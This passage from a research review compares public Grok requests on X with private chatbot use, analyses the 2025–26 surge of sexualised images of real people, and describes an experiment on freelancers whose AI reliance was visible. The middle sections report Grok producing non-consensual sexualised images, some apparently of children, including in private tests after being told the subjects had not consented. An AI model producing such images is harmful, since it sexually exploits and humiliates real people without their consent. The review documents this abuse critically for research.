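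Aharon's topic breakdown raises similar doubts. Aharon classes 80.1% of the conversations as learning and education and only 3.9% as advanced technology and programming. However, Mireshghallah and colleagues found that writing code was one of the main tasks in ShareGPT, which Aharon names as an example of the platforms the chats came from. Aharon counts explanations of computer science as education, which may explain part of the difference, but such broad categories make it hard to tell who was sharing and why.

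The donated histories could provide a much better test. Karnam and colleagues offered participants an extra dollar for the list of conversations they had shared with others. Researchers could use those lists to compare each participant's shared and unshared chats, nearly all of which the participant had typed before knowing about the study. If the shared chats had a lower rate of misuse, the difference would mostly reflect what people chose to share, and its size would indicate how much of Knostic's 99% figure could be due to that selection.

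## What people ask Grok in public on X

People who ask Grok a question on X know they are asking it in public, whereas visitors to WildChat may have clicked through an agreement and forgotten it. A user writes "@grok" and a request in a post, and the chatbot's answer appears as a reply, usually within a few minutes. Other people can read both posts and see the user's account name next to the request.

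X has let users ask Grok questions in public since March 2025. Each post also has a button that opens a private chat with Grok, so someone who only wants a post explained doesn't need to ask in front of others. Wack and Warren (2026) note in *Fact-check?* that at busy times Grok now answers public questions only from paying subscribers.

### What the public requests are for

For *Grok in the Wild* (2026), Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 English-language exchanges with Grok between 15 August and 17 November 2025. They aimed for 500 of Grok's replies a day, spread over the hours in proportion to traffic. For each reply they also retrieved the request, the post the request answered and the post that opened the conversation. Four of the researchers read samples of 200 conversations a week for three weeks and settled on ten kinds of request, plus "other". The team then used Google's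 Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the whole collection into these categories.

To check the sorting, two researchers classified 100 exchanges by hand. Gemini's labels agreed with theirs at 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers had revised Gemini's instructions after it first scored 0.60, apparently on the same 100 exchanges, so it may have done somewhat worse on the rest. It sometimes labeled an argument with Grok as a request for information, so the true share of debates is probably higher than reported.

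*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used a different language model to sort 169,137 requests in all languages from Grok's first twelve weeks on X.

| Kind of request | Mei and colleagues | Bobek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 51.0% | 36.6% |
| Checking whether a claim is true | 21.7% | 17.8% |
| Getting support for one's own argument | 18.9% | Included in debate |
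| Debate | 13.5% (with Grok itself) | 12.5% |
| Opinion or advice | 12.8% | No separate category |
| Creative requests | 12.4% | 9.9% (humour only) |

The first column adds up to more than 100% because an exchange could belong to several categories. Bobek and colleagues gave each request a single purpose, and that difference alone would make the first column's figures higher. Information is the most common category in both studies, followed by checking claims.

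It is less clear how common fact-checking is. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a similar bot from Perplexity between February and September 2025, only 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The language models used in the other studies may have counted vaguer challenges as fact-checks too. Even so, Indicator's *Grok is this true?* reports from the same research that this exact question was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

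In *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) grouped 182,707 conversations from March to October 2025 by topic and concluded that users often ask Grok to settle heated political disputes. The ten largest of their 1,112 topics include Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine and vaccine safety. The collection probably exaggerates the role of politics, because it seems to favour popular conversations. Grok's replies in it averaged 38.8 likes, compared with 0.78 in Mei and colleagues' sample. Politics accounted for 37% of conversations in that sample and 38% in Bobek and colleagues', where entertainment was almost as common.

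### How private requests differ

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by company economists and David Deming of Harvard University, covers 1.5 million conversations. Practical guidance, such as tutoring, how-to advice and health tips, accounted for 28.3% of messages, writing for 28.1% and seeking information for 21.3%. Programming made up 4.2%, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9%.

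Newer figures look similar. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that guidance, writing and information were still the most common uses in the summer of 2026, while images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the work-related share of messages fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) notes that these data exclude company accounts and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use.

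People rarely ask Grok for help with writing or programming in public. Neither study of Grok has a category for drafting an email or fixing code, and Mei and colleagues based their categories on the conversations they read. If people used Grok on X as they use ChatGPT, the first 600 or so conversations the researchers read would have included about 170 writing requests and 25 programming requests. The researchers are very unlikely to have overlooked so many, although they may have counted some of the writing requests as creative.

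Personal advice also seems rare in public. The 12.8% for opinion and advice includes predictions and views on subjects such as military aid to Ukraine. The researchers assigned Grok a single role in each exchange and classed it as an adviser in only 0.6% of cases. Some people asked personal questions, such as whether it is acceptable to date a co-worker, but the researchers found little of the emotional dependence and sensitive disclosure that other studies have described in private chats.

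Health comes up in public about as often as in private, but the questions may be different. Bobek and colleagues found that 8.7% of public exchanges touched on health, compared with 10.1% of donated ChatGPT conversations in which it was the main subject. The 8.7% includes arguments about health policy. In one conversation from Migliarini and colleagues, a user asks about the side effects of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative, and then whether the US Centers for Disease Control is a reliable source, neither of which reveals anything about the user's own health.

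Requests to judge a dispute or win an argument seem to appear only in public partly because OpenAI's broad categories include none for checking claims or arguing. A ChatGPT user who asks whether a news story is true probably counts as seeking information. People can also ask a chatbot in private to take their side, as one of the Korean account sharers did after a fight with their girlfriend. On X, however, the other person in the dispute can read the question and the verdict.

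Bobek and colleagues conclude that putting AI on a social network does not fundamentally change what people use it for. Mei and colleagues disagree. In 42.8% of the exchanges they studied, Grok's role was to argue for the user, argue against the user or decide what was true. Information is a leading use both on and off social networks, which fits Bobek and colleagues' conclusion, but people on the network rarely use AI to draft anything and often argue, which does seem fundamentally different.

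### Asking so that others see the answer

Some requests to Grok are clearly performances for an audience. Mei and colleagues describe someone who repeatedly asked Grok to name ten more anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of Covid-19. A user who only wanted the names could have asked privately, but each new public list repeated the point to anyone following the argument.

Another user asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to people mentioned in a birthday book for Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The user evidently knew the saying already and asked about it to set up the second question, which invited Grok to make the accusation in the user's place.

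Other requests are harder to interpret. In Migliarini and colleagues' collection, a user asked Grok which of three Nigerian politicians it would choose based on competence, capacity and credibility. The user may have wanted advice on how to vote, or a public endorsement of a politician they already favoured.

Wack and Warren tried to separate sincere questions from rhetorical ones. They collected 47,899 posts from January and February 2026 that asked Grok to check something, using phrases such as "is this true". A language model classed 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question, and the researchers noticed that some users tag Grok to mock the person who wrote the post. The figure depends on the model's judgement of tone, which is hard to judge in short posts. If it is roughly right, about a quarter of these apparent requests for information were aimed at other readers.

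Asking Grok may also be a safer way to contradict someone. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 in which they called on Grok. Within a day, the person making the correction had been personally attacked in 36 of the self-written cases and in none of the Grok cases.

The difference is striking, but the comparison may not be fair. The study included only corrections that had received at least one reply, and Grok's own answer may have counted as that reply, so some of the 50 corrections made through Grok may have had no replies from people. Asking whether a claim is true is also milder than calling it false, whether or not a chatbot is involved. And because the study observed behaviour without asking about motives, it cannot show that users turned to Grok for protection.

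People can also make hostile requests for the sake of an audience. Bobek and colleagues classed nearly 700 requests in their sample (0.4%) as harassment. Users asked Grok to make a person in a picture bald and obese, or to define "woke" for "this idiot". Such mockery works better when the target and others can see it, so visibility may encourage it.

The low rate of harassment is weak evidence that visibility deters misuse. The researchers found requests by tracing back from Grok's replies, so they missed every request that Grok left unanswered. Mei and colleagues found that only about 62% of posts mentioning Grok received a reply. If Grok ignored abusive requests more often than others, the sample understates their share. The sample also ends in May 2025, months before the surge in public requests for sexualised images that the next section covers.

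### A small audience

Half of Grok's replies in the sample from Mei and colleagues had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, and three-quarters had no likes. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views. The posts that opened the conversations had a median of 39,304 views. Users typically called on Grok 7.8 hours after the opening post, when most readers had presumably moved on. Half of these users had 184 or fewer followers.

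Someone who tags Grok under a post with 39,000 views may picture a large audience that never sees the question. The researchers Alice Marwick and danah boyd call this an "imagined audience", and it can still change what people ask. The view counts are for Grok's replies, so they don't show exactly how many people saw the questions.

Even a few readers can affect what people ask Grok. Someone trying to win an argument may care only whether their opponent sees Grok's answer. Someone with an embarrassing question may worry less about the 20 people who see it today than about an employer who finds the post next year.

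Fear of looking dependent on AI could also discourage people from asking again. Bobek and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why 76.8% of users appear only once in their data. But their data is only a sample of Grok's replies. A user who tagged Grok 20 times could easily appear once, so the figure is weak evidence of how often people come back.

Deleted posts might reveal more about regret. When Mei and colleagues looked for Grok's replies again after 48 hours, about 15% were unavailable. In most of the deleted cases they checked, the user's question was gone too. The researchers had saved the questions shortly after users posted them, so they could compare the deleted questions with the ones still up. If personal questions were much more common among the deleted ones, some users probably regretted asking in public.

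### Where in a conversation people ask

All the requests in Mei and colleagues' sample are public, but they come at different points in a conversation. Some open it, others reply to its first post, and about half come deeper in the thread. The table omits a small intermediate group, in which the user answered a direct reply to the first post.

| Kind of request | Opens the conversation | Answers the first post | Deeper in the thread |
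|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 42.1% | 67.4% | 39.1% |
| Creative requests | 25.6% | 12.6% | 11.0% |
| Opinion or advice | 23.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| Checking a claim | 11.2% | 27.9% | 17.6% |
| Support for one's own argument | 11.1% | 10.6% | 25.4% |
| Debate with Grok | 2.0% | 0.3% | 25.9% |

Requests for advice and creative work are about twice as common in posts that start a conversation as in replies. Argument is most common deeper in the thread, and fact-checking is most common in direct replies to the first post. Wack and Warren's data fit this pattern, since about 85% of the posts still online that people had asked Grok to verify were not replies.

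People ask Grok for advice more often in posts that open a conversation than in replies, even though followers can generally come across opening posts more easily. This suggests that fear of being seen is not the main reason people rarely ask for advice in public, since that fear should make them avoid asking most where they are most visible. The test is rough, because the researchers do not report views separately for each position, and most of the advice may not have been sensitive.

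The earlier posts in a thread explain the pattern better. Someone writing an opening post has no earlier claim to check and no opponent to refute, so the request looks more like one to a private chatbot. Debate is almost absent from the first two columns because people can hardly debate with Grok before it has answered.

Opening posts made up 6.4% of this sample but 20.2% of Bobek and colleagues' sample. People may have experimented more when Grok was new, or how often they open a conversation may vary between languages. Either way, the mix of public requests depends partly on how many of them begin a conversation, even if everyone is equally visible.

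### Why visibility is only one explanation

Programming questions are a useful check on the comparison with ChatGPT because fear of an audience is unlikely to explain why programmers rarely ask Grok for help on X. They have asked each other for help on public forums for decades, and they have better places than X to do it. People who want a cover letter edited may also go elsewhere, since a reply under a stranger's post is an awkward place to work on a document. If a platform's purpose can keep people from using it for tasks that few would hide, it may also explain much of the lack of requests for personal advice.

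The users differ as well. More than three-quarters of those whose profiles Mei and colleagues collected had posted on X at least 1,000 times, so the sample consists largely of people used to speaking in public. Grok argued on the user's behalf in 31.4% of exchanges with people whose profiles concerned political identity, but in 7.5% of those with enthusiasts for blockchain-based web services, although both groups were asking in public.

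The chatbots also work differently. Grok on X can draw on live posts, so it is useful for checking a rumour that began an hour ago. The differences between public Grok requests and private ChatGPT messages therefore reflect the audience, the users, the product and the purpose of the site, and these studies cannot separate those effects.

xAI, the company behind Grok, could remove several of these differences by comparing what the same people ask when they tag the chatbot in public with what they ask through the private button on a post. The model would also be the same, and in both cases the user would be looking at a post. If people asked for support in an argument when they tagged Grok, but asked about their own health or money when they used the button, the audience would be a likely reason.

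This comparison would show how people divide their requests between the two channels, but not whether they drop any. To test that, xAI could let a random half of users tag Grok in a way that hides both the request and the answer from everyone else, then count each group's requests across all of Grok's public and private channels. If the group with the hidden option asked a larger number of sensitive questions, that would suggest that being watched deters people from asking them. If both groups asked the same number, but the group with the hidden option asked fewer of them in the private chat, that would suggest that being watched moves those questions to the private chat.

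Researchers outside xAI could run a smaller version by paying X users to donate their private Grok histories, as Karnam and colleagues did with ChatGPT, and matching them to the same users' public posts. The Grok chats that Google indexed in 2025 would not work, because users chose which ones to share and outsiders cannot reliably match them to X accounts.

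## Public requests for sexualised images from Grok

From late December 2025, X users publicly asked Grok to sexualise photographs of real people, most of them women, and Grok posted the pictures publicly in reply. Outsiders estimate that it posted well over a million sexualised images in nine days, which suggests that an audience alone is not enough to deter misuse.

### How the surge began

xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website since August 2025, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit organisation. In December the company gave all users tools for generating and editing images, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports from a lawsuit by the state of Virginia. Requests to undress people in photographs increased on X throughout that month.

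Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that making and spreading a sexualised fake used to take four steps: finding a suitable program, obtaining a picture of the victim, generating the fake in private and publishing it somewhere else. On X, the picture was often already posted, and a user could have Grok generate and publish the fake with a single reply.

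On 31 December, Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that Grok had posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the previous nine days. In the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, 14 times as many.

Around 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

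### How many images were sexualised

Three groups estimated what share of Grok's images were sexualised during the surge. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) presented the first analysis, carried out for AI Forensics. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, and The New York Times then published theirs on the same day.

| Estimate | Dates | Sample | What it counted | Result |
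|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images requested by 8,500 users | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or swimwear | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 images drawn at random from 4.6 million | People in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, in sexual poses, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or about 1.8 million of 4.4 million |

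Most of the difference between 41% and 65% probably comes from whether the researchers included men. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women, so women in minimal attire made up about 43% of the whole sample. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the CCDH's three million images depicted women, which is also a little over 40% of all the images, sexualised or not.

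All three groups used AI models to classify the images. Bouchaud confirmed the proportions by looking at 100 images, and the reporters checked a selection of theirs. Classification errors alone are unlikely to explain a count of millions of sexualised images.

The CCDH's estimate of three million sexualised images does not show how many people were victims or how many requests were abusive. The CCDH did not examine the prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so its total includes people Grok invented from text descriptions as well as real people whose photographs it altered. Some of the real people had asked for the images themselves. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* describes adult-content creators who asked Grok to undress them in their own pictures to profit from the attention.

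Still, the requests researchers did examine suggest that much of it was abuse. In Bouchaud's separate sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter asked for an image. About 95% of the posts were replies, and 97.5% of those were to somebody else. Only 6% of the 20,000 images showed a public figure the model recognised, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

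*Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), covers 1,625 requests to alter pictures of people, all from a single hour on 7 January. Of the 1,168 requests aimed at women, 98% were sexual. Of the 457 aimed at men, 66% were sexual, and many were meant to humiliate. CIR found the requests by keyword search, so these percentages describe abusive requests rather than everything people asked of Grok.

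The estimates for children are less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children and used them to estimate a total of about 23,000. With only 101 images, chance alone could put the true figure about a fifth higher or lower. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, but the method doesn't support treating the estimate as a minimum. In a sample of the same size, Bouchaud manually identified 30 images of very young-looking women and girls in minimal attire. Even at that lower rate, 4.6 million images would include almost 7,000 of this kind.

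### Why the share fell in January

By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%, according to AI Forensics. Requests to Grok were just as visible as on New Year's Eve, so a change in visibility cannot explain the fall.

The restrictions are the most likely cause of the fall from 53% to below 10%. Conger and colleagues found that after X tightened them, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, so some people were evidently still asking in public. The percentages cover only the images Grok produced, so the fall does not show that people had become more reluctant to ask.

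The requirement to pay seems to explain the drop in the number of images better than the change in their content. Verified users had requested 22% of the images before the limit and almost all afterwards. If subscribers had wanted the same mixture of images as everyone else, the total would have dropped but the sexualised share would have stayed the same. AI Forensics infers that X had also introduced some technical safeguards, apparently around or shortly before the second announcement.

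In the same two weeks, France, Britain and California also opened investigations, and users may have been getting tired of the joke. Subscribers had more reason to be cautious than other users because they had given X their billing details, which CIR argues makes them easier to trace and ban. If that discouraged anyone, they were responding to being watched by the company rather than by the public. These changes came within days of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

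### What the same chatbot produced in private

X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where other users cannot see what someone asks. AI Forensics reports that people used the app and website to make far more explicit material than Grok posted on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. It analysed 2,000 conversations there and found the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity.

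That does not mean most private requests were sexual. AI Forensics does not explain how it selected the 2,000 conversations, and outsiders normally see a private chat only if the user shares it or somebody leaks it. People who share links to their Grok images may be more likely than other users to have made pornography.

Journalists tested the private service. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine reporters gave the chatbot photographs and told it that the people in them had not consented. Malwarebytes reports that Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts, and five days later in response to 29 of 43. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that a journalist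 for The Verge likewise got Grok to undress him in his own photographs through the app, the website and the private chat on X.

These tests show what Grok would do, but not how often people asked for it. The only figure for overall use is that adult uses account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic, as reported in Bell's *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (2026). 24matins' *Grok* (2026) traces the claim to two former xAI employees who spoke to the news site The Information. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't measure misuse, because adult use includes erotic stories and sexual role-play that harm nobody.

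xAI applied different limits to Grok's website and its public account, so the more explicit private images don't by themselves show that people behave worse when nobody is watching. A user who wanted full nudity could get it from the website but often not from the public account, regardless of whether he minded being seen. The previous section's comparison of the same users' public and private requests would help here, provided that xAI also counted the requests Grok refused.

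CIR found that the private website required no login or payment, so users who cared about being seen could have gone there. People still made a very large number of requests on X. Some may not have known about the website or may have found it easier to reply on X, while others presumably wanted the picture to appear under the victim's post.

Indicator quotes a user in a Telegram group where people exchanged sexual deepfakes. He complained that public requests under women's posts would ruin Grok for this purpose, and wrote, "Should be done in private groups." He was worried about losing the tool, not about his reputation. After the January restrictions, others may have followed his advice, but no outsider can tell how many requests disappeared and how many moved to the app, so r_m from the first section is unknown.

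### What was left after the restrictions

Fontana and colleagues studied requests on X from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after both restrictions. They set up ten accounts to visit the public list of Grok's replies at random times and save the latest conversations, about 20 per visit. This produced 2,039,067 conversations, a roughly random sample of recent public use.

Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, or 2.5%. During the surge, at least a quarter of the posts in Bouchaud's sample had asked for an image. Requests aren't the same as finished images, but the difference between the two shares suggests that making images had become a much smaller part of what people did with Grok in public.

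The researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041 conversations. They then looked for cases in which the user had explicitly asked for an intimate or sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced it:

1. A multimodal AI model, which can examine pictures as well as text, read each conversation and compared the original picture with Grok's version. It flagged 2,643 conversations.
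2. One researcher reviewed all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, which is 3.05% of the 50,041. Only one person did this, to spare the others from seeing the material.
3. The researchers checked the model against their own judgement on a separate set of 200 conversations. It missed very few cases but raised many false alarms, which is why the manual review was necessary.

The 3.05% is not comparable with the 53% from December, because Bouchaud counted any picture of someone in minimal attire, while Fontana and colleagues counted only those that followed an explicit request to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions, so they do not claim that such requests became rarer or more common. Their figure may seriously understate how many people were still asking, because it leaves out requests that Grok refused and posts that users or X had already deleted.

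The abuse was spread over time, with confirmed cases making up a few per cent of the conversations with images on most days and slightly more than 6% on one day. About 86% of the cases had a single target, and 81% of the targets looked feminine. The model classified 23% of the targets as private individuals, but that share is rough because the model assigned people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time in a check.

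Fontana and colleagues could not establish whether the people in the pictures had consented, because they did not know who was behind each account, and users who claimed to be the person pictured might have been lying. Users made this claim in 57 of the 1,526 cases. Excluding these leaves 1,469 cases (2.94%), some of which may also have been consensual, for example if an adult-content creator had asked a partner or an assistant to make the request. The researchers consider most of them likely to be non-consensual, which seems reasonable, but 2.94% is not a confirmed rate of abuse. They also disagreed with each other about some of the 200 test conversations, for example because an earlier picture was missing, or over whether an image was intimate or showed a real person.

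### A small group of repeat requesters

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, 4.2% of the 19,998 in the sample who had obtained an image from Grok. Most of these users (669) appeared once, while the other 170 accounted for 857 cases, or 56.2%. The nine most active users made 309 requests, a fifth of the total and an average of 34 each in just over five weeks.

| Users with a confirmed case | Number of users | Cases | Share of cases |
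|---|---|---|---|
| One case in the sample | 669 | 669 | 43.8% |
| Two or more cases | 170 | 857 | 56.2% |
| The nine most active (included in the row above) | 9 | 309 | 20.3% |

The sample covers only part of what people asked Grok, so some of the 669 probably made other requests that the researchers did not see. The true share of repeat requesters is therefore likely higher.

An audience did not deter the nine most active users, who each kept making requests after seeing their earlier ones appear in public under the same account name. The behaviour of the 669 is harder to explain. Some may have been curious once, some may have felt ashamed afterwards, and others may have moved to the private app.

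Because of this concentration, X would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%) if it had suspended every account after its first case in the sample, provided that nobody returned under another name. Returning would have been harder than before, because users now had to pay for access. Fontana and colleagues similarly suggest that restricting repeat requesters could reduce the problem without eliminating it.

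### Why an audience did not stop them

Pseudonyms partly explain why people make these requests in public. Bouchaud examined the profiles of people who had asked Grok for images and found a face in 30% of the profile pictures and a first name in 27% of the usernames, so at least 43% of the profiles had neither. Viewers who see only an invented name can condemn the request but cannot report it to the requester's employer or family.

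However, many requesters were not hiding their identities especially carefully. Only six of the 20 most active accounts in CIR's data dated from 2025, and CIR could link 16 of the 20 to at least a rough location. If people had planned to avoid responsibility, more of them would presumably have opened new accounts. An old account can still have an invented name, but its owner has more to lose if it is shut down. The subscribers in the later study had also given X a way to identify them, and 839 of them made such requests anyway.

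The lack of consequences therefore seems more important. On 3 January, Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would be treated as if they had uploaded it. Four days later, CIR still found more than 1,600 requests in one hour to alter pictures of people. Publishing non-consensual intimate deepfakes was already a crime in the United States, but a user could see hundreds of others doing something similar, apparently without punishment. xAI did not sue a user until July 2026, when it accused a South Carolina man of making child sexual abuse material with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

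X was also slow to remove the images. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still available. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit in which researchers reported non-consensual nude images to X. The company removed none of them within three weeks, but promptly removed pictures the researchers reported as copyright violations.

SpaceXSI, the SpaceX subsidiary named in the lawsuits over Grok, disputes that it tolerated the abuse. In a statement quoted by Rankin, it says that it acts against accounts and notifies the police when users try to get around its safeguards. TechSpot reports that X made a similar promise in January, including permanent suspensions. Neither statement gives the number of accounts affected, so outsiders cannot check how likely a requester was to be punished. The threat of punishment may also not be enough to deter people.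 Fontana and colleagues mention a study of three sexual deepfake forums that found a new US law did not reduce activity.

Imitation probably helped the requests spread. Someone who sees a request under a photograph learns that Grok will comply and that other people consider it acceptable to ask. People can't learn this from requests in other users' private chats, because they don't see them. More than half of the requests in CIR's data used similar or repeated language, which is consistent with copying. But CIR had searched for particular keywords, which would turn up similar requests even if each person had the idea independently.

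Some users also had an approving audience in mind. A man who wants to humiliate a woman gains little if she and her followers never see the picture. CIR suspects that some of the requests aimed at men were coordinated harassment, in which one user after another targets the same person. None of these studies measured whether sexualised images attracted more likes or followers than other images, so there is no direct evidence that approval encouraged people to ask. The evidence that users sought approval is stronger for mockery than for sexual requests, many of which may have come from people who wanted the picture for themselves and did not mind others seeing them ask.

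Finally, Musk, the platform's owner, promoted the feature. The 14-fold increase began on the day he posted his own picture, which made light of what other users were doing to people without their consent. Indicator counted at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which he celebrated Grok's users and features. Other factors may also have contributed to the increase. The new tools had only just become available, it was the New Year holiday, and from 2 January onwards millions more people learned from news coverage what Grok could do. The total also includes harmless images.

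It isn't clear whether Musk's post changed the kind of images people wanted. Sexualised requests had started earlier, and an apology later posted on Grok's account said it had sexualised two young girls on 28 December. Bouchaud's 53% figure covers the week around the post, but most of those images may date from the last two days of that week, when far more people were using the feature.

Impunity and ease of use seem to best explain why people were willing to ask in public, and promotion and imitation why so many did so at once. But these explanations cover only the people who asked. Most of X's more than 500 million users never did, and some of them may have wanted to but decided against it because their friends or colleagues follow them. Estimating how many would require knowing how many people would have asked in private. The episode therefore shows that an audience is not enough to prevent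 misuse, but leaves open whether it prevents some.

### What publicity made it possible to count

Whether or not publicity deterred the requesters, it also let victims, journalists and researchers see the requests and images and demand that X act. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, before anyone had published a large count. AI Forensics published its figures on 5 January, and X introduced its first limit on 9 January. On 12 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation.

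The visible images probably prompted the first reactions, while the estimates showed that the problem went far beyond a few shocking examples. Vergnolle was still citing the estimate for children in December 2026, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, in discussing whether the European Commission can enforce its existing rules against X. Virginia and Oregon had sued Musk's companies in November.

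No comparable count exists for the private app. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that combats child sexual abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. This shows that such misuse occurs, but not how common it is. Only xAI has the data to determine that, and the company has an interest in a low number.

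Public pressure tends to affect the visible part of a service first. X restricted Grok's public account, while the app and website kept producing more explicit material. AI Forensics adds that the EU's Digital Services Act applied to X but, as of January 2026, not to Grok's separate services. If some users moved to those services, the actual improvement was smaller than the improvement in the public figures.

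Even public posts are hard to study. Fontana and colleagues applied to X for data under the Digital Services Act in late 2025. X refused, so they used their ten research accounts instead, though doing so probably broke X's rules. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* notes that the European Commission fined X 120 million euros at the end of 2025, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Musk sued the CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was pending in January 2026.

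The transparency that let researchers count these images also harmed the victims, because their friends, relatives and employers could see the images too. On 5 January, one woman replied to a sexualised picture of herself, "Immediately delete this." Other users asked why women had posted photographs of themselves at all, even when the original was a wedding picture or a professional portrait. CIR warns that people may become too afraid to post ordinary pictures. That would be a chilling effect on the targets of the requests rather than on the people who made them, and nobody has yet measured it.

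## An experiment on workers whose evaluator could see their AI use

People who asked Grok to undress strangers had little to lose from being seen, but a freelancer who hopes to be rehired has more at stake, even when using AI exactly as the employer intended. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) randomly assigned whether an evaluator could see how much freelancers relied on AI, so selection cannot explain the difference between the groups. Earlier research found that judges used algorithmic recommendations differently under greater public scrutiny, but that scrutiny came with elections, which also changed what the judges stood to lose.

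### The job and the evaluator

In July 2025, Almog posted a 30-minute job on the freelance marketplace Upwork under the company name BuildingAI and hired 450 people. All were in the United States and had done data annotation (labelling the examples AI systems learn from) or similar work. One withdrew after Almog explained the research, leaving 449.

Each worker sorted 50 blurred images, one at a time:

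1. The worker chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear", "bicycle" or "oven".
2. The screen then showed an AI system's answer. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time and that it sometimes missed images that people find easy.
3. If the two answers matched, the worker went on to the next image. If they differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's, but could not choose a third.

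Workers had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, so Almog could tell exactly when they followed it. He measured reliance on AI as the share of all images on which a worker switched to the AI's answer.

Afterwards, a human resources specialist scored each worker's anonymous profile from 0 to 100. In the private group (150 workers), the specialist saw only the percentage of correct final answers. In the public group (150), the specialist also saw how often the worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's. In a third group (149), the specialist saw both figures too, but the workers also read that the company had assured the specialist of every candidate's good record.

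Workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist's only instruction was to judge who would be most accurate in another session of the same task, again with AI. A specialist who followed that instruction had no reason to reward independence from AI for its own sake.

The job paid $10 whatever the result. The company promised to use the specialist's scores to help choose 30% of workers to invite back for another half-hour at $20. The chance of an invitation ranged from 22% for the lowest-scoring tenth of each group to 40% for the highest, although the instructions did not state these odds.

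### Fewer switches and more mistakes

Workers relied less on the AI when the specialist could see their reliance on it. The table combines the two groups whose reliance was visible because their results were almost identical.

| Per 100 images | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 55.3 | 56.1 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5 | 26.2 |
| Final answer correct | 79.1 | 76.4 |

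The share of switches fell by 4.3 percentage points, or about 14%. Allowing for chance, the true fall is probably between 1.6 and 7 points. On images where the AI disagreed with the worker, switching fell from 64% to 56%.

Over 100 images, an average worker in the private group gets 55 right alone, switches about 30 times and finishes with 79 correct answers. A worker whose reliance is visible does about as well alone but switches only 26 times and, as a result, finishes with 76. The specialist can see this lower accuracy too.

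A worker who accepted every AI recommendation would have got 85 right, so both groups relied on the AI too little. Workers whose evaluator could see their AI use relied on it even less. The share of them who did better than the AI alone was 18.5%, compared with 24.7% in the other group.

The effect was stable over the 50 images. It was also similar for men and women, white and minority workers, people with different levels of education, and new and experienced workers on the site.

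### Testing other explanations

Workers whose reliance on AI was visible spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, on top of an average of 21, but their first answers were not measurably more accurate. The extra time could mean that they tried harder on their own because they expected to use less AI. The lack of a measurable gain in accuracy suggests that few of them secretly consulted another AI system before answering, which would have been a form of displacement.

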